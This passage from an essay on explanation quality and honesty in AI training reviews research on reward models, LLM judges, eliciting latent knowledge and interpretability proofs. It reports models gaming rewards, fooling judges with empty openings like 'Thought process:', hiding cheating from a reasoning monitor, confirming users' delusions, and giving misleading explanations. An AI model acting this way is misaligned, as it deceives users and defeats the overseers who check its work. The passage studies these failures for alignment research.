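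The proposed remedy is to ask the model the question again without the forbidden information. If the answer changes, a program adds a note to the original response that the model used the information, and the reward model scores the response with the note included. A stricter version adds the note only when the forbidden information led to the correct or stereotyped answer.

The table shows results after direct preference optimization, the method GEAR used. An explanation counts as misleading if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when it had the forbidden information, and the explanation doesn't disclose that the model used it.

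| Training | Misleading explanations, algebra | Misleading explanations, pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary reward model | 33.9% | 25.0% |
| Admission added whenever the answer changed | 35.2% | 7.5% |
| Admission added under the stricter rule | 32.5% | 11.7% |

The remedy worked well for pronouns but made little difference in algebra, probably because the reward model scored correct answers above wrong ones even when the explanation disclosed use of the book. A copied answer with that disclosure could therefore still score higher than a wrong answer reached without the book. Researchers also need to know which information to remove, which is easy when they have planted a solution in the prompt but hard when a model's hypothesis draws on all of its training data.

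### Model judges and written rubrics

Reward models tend to learn the shortcuts that human raters take. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that people often approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. They also describe a 2023 experiment in which Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A language model trained with that reward model wrote longer answers of lower quality.

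One remedy is to estimate how much of each score comes from length and subtract that amount. But people like explanations with more mechanisms, and these explanations take more words, so the correction could remove credit for useful content as well as padding.

Many developers now have a language model grade outputs against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way on medical questions, with a separate rubric for each question. That model scored higher on a medical benchmark than one trained on a single overall rating from a judge. But the benchmark also uses rubrics and a model judge, so the higher score may partly reflect skill at satisfying that kind of grader.

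Salimi and colleagues' reward for covering the evidence and reasoning from it works much like a short rubric. It outperformed a reward for correctness alone, and this result is stronger evidence because the test questions had right answers.

A rubric can still favor length. If it awards a point for each of ten items and never deducts any, a model can raise its score by mentioning all ten, whether or not they belong in the same explanation. A rubric for explanations would also need to deduct points for false claims and for details that explain nothing. The judge would then have to recognize those flaws, which was hard for the nonexperts in the neuroscience experiments.

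Model judges also have weaknesses that people don't share. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. Some accepted responses consisting only of a colon or a phrase such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed this when a model in training stopped solving problems and produced only short openings like these. They trained a new judge on extra examples of empty openings labeled as wrong, and it almost never made this mistake. A model in training may still find other tricks that this fix doesn't cover.

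A judge that reads the model's reasoning can also teach it to hide cheating. Ferreira and colleagues cite experiments by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to monitor another model's reasoning during training. When they penalized reasoning that revealed cheating on programming tasks, the monitored model learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Do language models favor lovely explanations?

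In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (March 2026), Chacón Sartori drew on Lipton's distinction to argue that this is a general problem. Developers train language models to write text that people find compelling, so the models may become good at lovely explanations that are unlikely to be true. In that case, a fluent explanation would be little reason to trust a model, and lovelier explanations might even make it more misleading.

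Chacón Sartori tested Claude Opus 4.5 on two tasks. In one, the model tried to make ten small programs run faster by changing the instructions to a compiler, the software that turns code into a form a computer can run. In the other, it adjusted the settings used to train a small image network. Before each change, the model explained what was limiting performance. Chacón Sartori then recorded whether the change helped and whether the measurement named in the explanation moved as predicted.

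| Task | Change helped | Explanation matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training an image network | 60% | 90% |

In one case, the model proposed a change to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed the same. The model's explanation was plausible but probably wrong, as we would expect from the argument.

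The other task fits the argument badly, because the same model, answering in the same format, gave explanations that matched the measurements 90 per cent of the time. The difference between the tasks is easier to explain by what the model could observe. When training a network, it could see the loss and how quickly the network was learning, whereas hardware counters give only indirect clues about why a program runs faster. This difference, which Chacón Sartori also emphasizes, suggests that the model lacked information, not that it preferred lovely explanations.

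The experiments also don't measure loveliness, since nobody rated the explanations. Without a comparison to a model from before preference training, they can't show that such training caused the errors. Chacón Sartori treats coherence as constant because the required format forced every answer into a consistent chain of reasoning. The data therefore can't show that more coherent explanations were less accurate.

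Checking an explanation against measurements is also an imperfect test. A correct explanation fails if the counters are too coarse to detect the effect, and a wrong one passes if the measurement happens to change. Chacón Sartori estimates the uncertainty at 10 to 15 points, too small to account for the gap between 41 and 90 per cent. In a further test, having models reason for longer reduced the rate of mismatches between success and explanation from 50 to 20 per cent but didn't improve performance.

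Chacón Sartori says that two tasks can show only that an explanation can be coherent without being accurate, and the evidence supports that much. Showing that preference training favors loveliness would require rating a model's explanations before and after the training and checking each one against the facts. The study of wrong answers about stories came close to this, but its reward models couldn't check the facts.

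### When human preferences are a good guide

People seem to judge explanations better when they have the information they need. Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012) found that children aged four to six considered both simplicity and probability when choosing between explanations. Adults showed no preference for simplicity in the same task, which made the numbers and causes easy to see. The adults in the alien experiments may therefore have relied on simplicity because the probabilities were hard to work out.

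People also adjust their preference for simplicity to the subject. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo report that *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) found the preference to be stronger for physical events than for social ones, which plausibly do have more causes. In a supplementary study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people's estimates changed with whether the wording implied that the symptoms arose independently, and that they changed in the direction the rules of probability require. A fixed penalty on the number of causes would not account for these differences.

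A preference for good explanations may help even when it departs from Bayes' rule. Lombrozo's review describes simulations in which a rule that gives extra credit to better explanations usually reached the right answer sooner than Bayes' rule, though Bayes' rule was more accurate on average over the long run. These results don't answer van Fraassen's betting argument against such rules, but a scientist choosing which hypothesis to test next may care more about speed.

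People can also be better judges than models. In the IBE-Eval study, two of the researchers picked the correct answer far more often than GPT-3.5 did, though they knew the subject well and current models would probably do much better than GPT-3.5. Like the neuroscience experts' result, this is a reason to use expert raters where possible.

Rewarding correctness was the most effective safeguard for the story and programming models. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Detecting misleading answers afterwards didn't work. The researchers trained a probe on the model's internal activations, but it did little better than chance on programs from the model trained to pass two simple tests, even though the same method had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly.

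## Using explanation length to select for honest answers

Rewarding correct answers requires someone who knows them. For questions nobody can check, some alignment researchers have proposed favoring models that are simple, fast or easy to explain, in the hope that this selects the honest ones. Much of this work is theoretical argument about hypothetical systems. Experiments so far have tested parts of the proposals, but not whether they make a model honest.

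### Two reporters that agree in training

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible plan to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system carries out plans whose footage looks good. One plan might keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and tampers with the camera so that the footage looks the same. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations, but people see only the predicted footage.

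The proposed remedy is a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Designers train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer perfectly on those cases. One is a "direct translator", which finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what is represented there, and the other is a "human simulator", which works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and reports that. Their answers differ only when the footage would fool people.

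As with green and grue, the honest model and the simulator both fit all the data, so the outcome depends on what else the training favors. If people mislabel some of the training cases, accuracy itself favors the simulator, which reproduces their mistakes.

### Penalizing complexity

A complexity penalty might seem to favor the translator, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the translator only has to locate each human concept in the predictor. Training a separate reporter for each question would increase this advantage, because each translator would have to locate only a few concepts.

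The length penalty can fail when the predictor's concepts are far from human ones. Suppose a reporter that simulates a person takes 1,000,000 bits for any predictor. A reporter that translates the predictor's concepts into human ones takes 200,000 bits if the predictor represents solid objects, and 300,000 more for each step down to molecules, atoms and fields. The translator is shorter for the first three kinds of predictor, but it takes 1,100,000 bits for fields, so the penalty favors the simulator. Raising the penalty's weight wouldn't help, because both reporters fit the training data equally well and the shorter one scores better at any weight.

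Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks. They also reject any training strategy for which they can construct a plausible failure. Their counterexample therefore shows that a complexity penalty can select a dishonest reporter, but not how often it would.

Consistency probes have detected a character's opinion, which is some evidence that a short reporter isn't necessarily honest. But the prompt stated that opinion, so a probe could find it without simulating anyone.

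### Penalizing computation time

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation. To answer even one question, the simulator has to work through a person's reasoning about the footage. The translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and this advantage may grow as predictors become more capable.

Translation could still be slow if the predictor is large, since finding one fact might require combining information from a huge number of places. The simulator may also have an easy task on the training questions. Some inferences are extremely hard, such as working out the contents of an encrypted message, but both reporters may fail on questions that depend on them, which would give the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of questions could make honesty the faster strategy.

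"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses penalizing the reporter for how much of the predictor's calculation it waits for. The predicted footage comes last, so a simulator that needs the footage should get a larger penalty. But a reporter could reduce its penalty by answering "yes" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that people will believe it is. Suppose a robber first rigs the camera perfectly and then decides whether to steal the diamond. This reporter would answer "yes" before the predictor had worked out whether the theft happens.

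Another proposal rewards a kind of coherence by penalizing reporters whose answers to different cases are inconsistent. A simulator might, for example, report tampering in one case and deny it in a nearly identical case where the signs are hidden. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some dishonest set of answers would always pass such checks. They still think the checks could help, because giving consistent false answers across many cases may take more computation than answering truthfully.

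Other proposals would detect a simulator by testing whether it helps predict what people will say. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* objects that a simulator could be scrambled so that nobody could use it for such predictions. If simulating people is much simpler and faster than translation, even a scrambled simulator could be shorter and faster than a translator.

### Imitative generalization

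Imitative generalization replaces the fixed measure of simplicity with people's own sense of what is plausible. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version of a proposal by Christiano. Instead of training a network to answer questions directly, designers search for a hypothesis z that people can read, such as a set of written instructions. They choose the z that maximizes

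log prior(z) + Σ log P(y given x and z).

The prior is how plausible people find the instructions. The second term adds up, over the training examples, how probable people think the correct label y is for the input x if the instructions are right. With the signs reversed, the two terms together are the same sum as in minimum description length, except that people's judgments determine the code lengths.

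In Barnes's example, the task is to identify dog breeds, and every husky in the training photos stands on snow. A network could learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean "husky", and would fail on huskies standing on grass. People would find that rule a strange account of what a husky is. The table compares the rule with a more sensible description, using invented numbers and base-2 logarithms.

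| Instructions | Prior | Probability of each correct label | Score after 20 photos | Score after 200 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | 1 in 100 | 0.90 | −9.7 | −37.0 |
| A photo with white pixels in the lower half shows a husky | 1 in 10,000 | 0.95 | −14.8 | −28.1 |

After 20 photos, the description of the dog scores higher because of its prior. But in this example the snow rule fits slightly better, since people sometimes confuse huskies with other fluffy dogs, and it overtakes the description at the 86th photo. Barnes assumes that the two rules fit equally well, in which case the prior determines which one scores higher, however many photos there are. So people's judgment protects against a bad rule when the data can't distinguish it from a good one, but more data from the same biased source can outweigh that judgment. A more detailed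 description of huskies might fit as well as the snow rule.

People can't judge every candidate, so they compare pairs of hypotheses and pairs of labels, and models learn to imitate their judgments. As the search reaches new kinds of instructions, people make more comparisons and the designers retrain the models. People then use the winning instructions to label photos from the new set, including huskies on grass, and a final model learns to imitate those labels.

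Imitative generalization differs from rewarding a model for accurate predictions accompanied by plausible explanations. A model rewarded that way can predict in one way and explain itself in another, as the models that secretly used the "math book" did. In imitative generalization, people label the new photos by following the instructions, z, so what the search has learned affects the answers only through z.

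People's biases would also enter through the prior. For instance, the students in Lombrozo's study gave explanations that cited a single disease a two-bit bonus. That bonus would carry over to a hypothesis's score, though enough good data would outweigh it.

### Hypotheses people can't read or shouldn't trust

The method depends on people understanding z, the written instructions. If z contained everything a capable network had learned, it could be far too long to read. Barnes hopes that other AI systems could find the relevant parts and help people use them, but those systems would also have to be trustworthy. Some knowledge may not fit into words. People recognize dogs partly by unconscious pattern matching, and it is even less clear what instructions would let someone predict how a protein folds. Searching for a good z among long texts is also hard because there is no gradient to follow.

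Barnes's alternative is to make z a neural network with notes on what its parts do. People could then use a part labeled "floppy ears" without knowing how it detects ears. But the notes may be false, since the search could label a snow detector "husky" and the network would perform just as well on the training photos. People would have to notice that the supposed husky detector ignores ears, tail and fur, and give the network and its notes a low prior. That may be possible for dogs, but it is much harder when nobody knows what the right features are.

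Christiano and colleagues see the same problem with instructions that people can follow without understanding, such as "run this physics simulation". They would use imitative generalization to find the most useful instructions, and a solution to eliciting latent knowledge to learn what the simulation implies about things people care about. Imitative generalization would therefore depend on solving the reporter problem, at least for this kind of knowledge.

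Biddulph and Carroll (2026) tested part of this idea in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. In three settings with deliberately flawed rewards, they had a language model improve the written instructions given to another model, whose parameters stayed fixed. In one setting, the model earned more reward by confirming the delusions of users who trusted AI uncritically and correcting skeptical users. The improved instructions described this strategy explicitly. A model trained on the same reward by reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned in its reasoning that it treated the two groups differently.

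In all three settings, instructions that caused frequent gaming usually described it, and did so more reliably than the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. When another language model deleted these descriptions, gaming became less common and performance on the intended task generally improved. Biddulph and Carroll also shortened the instructions by removing parts that didn't raise the reward, which made the gaming strategy easier to see.

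The experiment also ran into the limits Barnes expected. In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words. Some instructions encouraged gaming without describing it, for example by telling the model that it was built to interact with a grading script. Instructions also needn't mention a bad habit the model already has. One commenter on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* saw strong similarities to imitative generalization and knew of no other experiments on it. But the search selected instructions for reward alone, without the human prior, so it tested whether people can read what a model learns, not whether their judgments steer the learning toward honest answers.

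### Explanation length is not program length

Another suggestion for training an honest reporter is to penalize the length of the shortest explanation of its behavior. This differs from penalizing program length or running time. A short program can compute a hash (a scrambled code) from the first 2,000 prime numbers, but the only explanation of why that particular hash comes out may be a record of the whole computation. A program that starts at zero and adds 2 a billion times takes many steps, but one sentence can explain why the result is even.

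The argument for this penalty is that an honest reporter finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and reports it. If a dishonest reporter used the same representation and then processed it further, its explanation would have to be longer. But a human simulator may never use that representation, because it only needs the footage and a model of people.

Much also depends on which behavior needs explaining. Explaining why the simulator's training answers are true requires explaining why people's beliefs about the diamond are correct in those cases, but explaining why the answers match people's labels requires only that the simulator reasons as people do. A training loss compares answers with labels, so it could easily favor the simulator's explanation.

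The suggestion also needs a way to measure explanations. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) measures an explanation by adding the number of bits needed to state it to the number of bits of surprise that remain once you have it. Its example is a circuit whose logic gates look random but which outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

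| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so noticing the gate removes more than half of the surprise. The remaining patterns show that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite answers, so one of them must be true. Applying ordinary MDL to the 256 outputs would yield the rule "always true", which is shorter but doesn't explain why this circuit always outputs "true".

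The number of bits again depends on the choice of code. Noticing the OR gate takes one bit because the method gives AND and OR equal probability. With four equally likely kinds of gate, it would take two bits.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested a stricter version of this idea on small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they turned explanations of how a network works into proofs that it reaches at least a certain accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the computation needed to carry it out. A good explanation should allow a short proof of high accuracy.

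The experiments used 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers did this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying the number they attended to. The table gives averages for four of the 102 proof strategies.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Analyze the network's three pathways separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
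| Use more of the explanation to skip further cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for quantities that barely vary | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Separating the pathways cut the computation by a factor of about four million and lost less than 5 points of guaranteed accuracy. The shorter proofs lost much more because they used worst-case assumptions for everything the explanation left out. Among proofs using the same simplification, the guarantees were tighter for networks where the simplification was more accurate. So a tight guarantee is evidence that an explanation is faithful as well as short.

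*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method on networks that had learned a kind of abstract arithmetic. When the researchers failed to prove useful guarantees for some of the networks, they learned that they didn't fully understand them. A common alternative is to alter parts of a network and see whether its behavior changes as the explanation predicts. That test seemed to support the explanation even for a network where it couldn't be right. But a failed proof isn't strong evidence against an explanation, which may be partly correct and still too incomplete to guarantee anything.

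The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is that small errors accumulate. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network at once, they had to allow for the worst possible combination of errors. Their bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. For this reason, the Alignment Research Center considers proofs unworkable for large networks. Its alternative is to assume that unexplained parts don't interact in any special way unless someone finds evidence that they do.

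### Which virtues interpretability methods neglect

Compact proofs also did well in a philosophical assessment published in May 2025. In the Explanatory Virtues Framework, Ayonrinde and Jaburi combine four accounts of good explanation. The Bayesian account includes descriptiveness and co-explanation, and Thomas Kuhn's includes consistency, simplicity and success on new data. They take from the physicist David Deutsch the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that small changes make it fit worse or become more complicated. Under the last account, explanations are better when they appeal to general laws.

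They apply these standards to four ways of explaining networks: grouping similar inputs, breaking a network's activity into features, tracing circuits, and compact proofs. They conclude that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. For instance, researchers usually study circuits one at a time and don't rate an explanation higher for using the same components for two tasks. They think compact proofs are promising because the method directly measures both accuracy and simplicity.

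The framework is a guide for choosing between explanations, not a test of whether the virtues lead to truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory virtues as reliable signs of truth, but van Fraassen and others dispute that they are. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do give a practical example of why the measure of simplicity matters. When researchers judged sets of features by description length instead of by how many features were active at once, they could more easily decide how many features to use, and the method stopped splitting features unnecessarily.

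### Training on the length of an explanation

The closest experiment to using explanation length as a loss trains only the explanation, without changing the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) studies crosscoders, which describe the activity in many layers of a network with one shared list of features. A proof based on a crosscoder becomes looser when several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained the crosscoder with a penalty for this.

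In a small story-writing model, the strongest feature's average share of the total influence on a neuron rose from 30 to 60 per cent, while the description of the network stayed almost as accurate. With one setting of the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the performance recovered by the full description, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty. Making the penalty five times as strong halved the performance recovered by the full description in the layer examined, which is another case of over-optimization. The method gives useful guarantees for single layers but not yet for a whole model.

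In 2024, the Alignment Research Center planned to find explanations by using gradient descent to minimize total surprise while the network itself was training. One intended use was eliciting latent knowledge. By 2026, it had methods that estimate the average output of certain networks more efficiently than by running them on random inputs, as its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports. But those networks had random weights, and the center was still working on extending the methods to trained ones.

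A trained network has structure that such an estimate would miss unless someone pointed it out. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center writes that the current best guess is to describe that structure with some form of compression, but that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial example. The group has mostly paused its work on detecting when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, as it would with a rigged camera, while it studies why trained models perform well at all.
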